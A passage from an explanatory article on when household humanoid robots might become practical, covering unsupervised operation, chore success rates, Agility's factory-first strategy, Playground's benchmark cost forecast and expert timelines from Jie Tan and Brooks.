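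The robot could also get round the problem by working while everyone is out. Rivière and Denain estimate that such a robot could be five times slower than a person without losing its value. Working in an empty home removes most of the risk of collisions, and nobody needs to stand within 3 metres of it. But the robot could still start a fire, hurt the dog or leave a wet floor for somebody to slip on. Frail or disabled people, who need the most help, are also often at home.

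A robot working alone needs more skill because nobody is there to free it if it gets stuck. If Helix 2.5 were left alone to tidy the toys, fold the towels and make the bed, it would finish all three only about 17% of the time, assuming each chore succeeded independently at the rate in Figure's test.

Agility prefers to start in factories and warehouses. It expects larger production to bring down the price and its deployments to provide training data. This route should help with cost, batteries and worn-out joints, but it seems less likely to solve the problems specific to homes. A robot that moves the same containers behind a barrier every day learns little about toddlers or toys under a sofa.

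### Forecasts

The nearest forecast, from Playground, is of test scores rather than sales. The best language model now completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a set of real-robot tests, taking about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. If the pace of improvement since September 2026 continues for another year, the best model would complete about nine in ten, taking around 3 minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter.

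The falling price comes entirely from fewer failures. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $P$, each completed task costs

$$\frac{c}{P}$$

Playground's figures imply a cost of about $11.50 per attempt, which comes to $115 per completed task at a 10% success rate and about $13 at 90%. The faster projection extends a trend only three months long, and most of the gain comes from two models released eight days apart. It also assumes that benchmark success will keep rising at the same rate, and it does not estimate how often the robots would hurt someone.

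Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, expects robots in daily life in 5 to 10 years (about 2031 to 2036). Rachman and colleagues quote him as saying that two years ago he would have answered "Maybe 10 years", and three years ago "Probably not in my lifetime". His estimate has changed so much so quickly that it could easily change again, in either direction. He doesn't say in that answer how many homes would have a robot or what it would cost, so his forecast might come true even if only a few wealthy households had a laundry robot.

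In 2025 Brooks predicted that there would be plenty of humanoid robots around 2040, but that they would look like neither today's humanoids nor people. His forecast assumes that the current way of training robots won't give them dexterous hands and that makers will have to change the body, for example by replacing legs with wheels. A company that already sells a wheeled robot with arms wouldn't have to wait until robots can walk safely, though its robot would still need hands that can load a washing machine.
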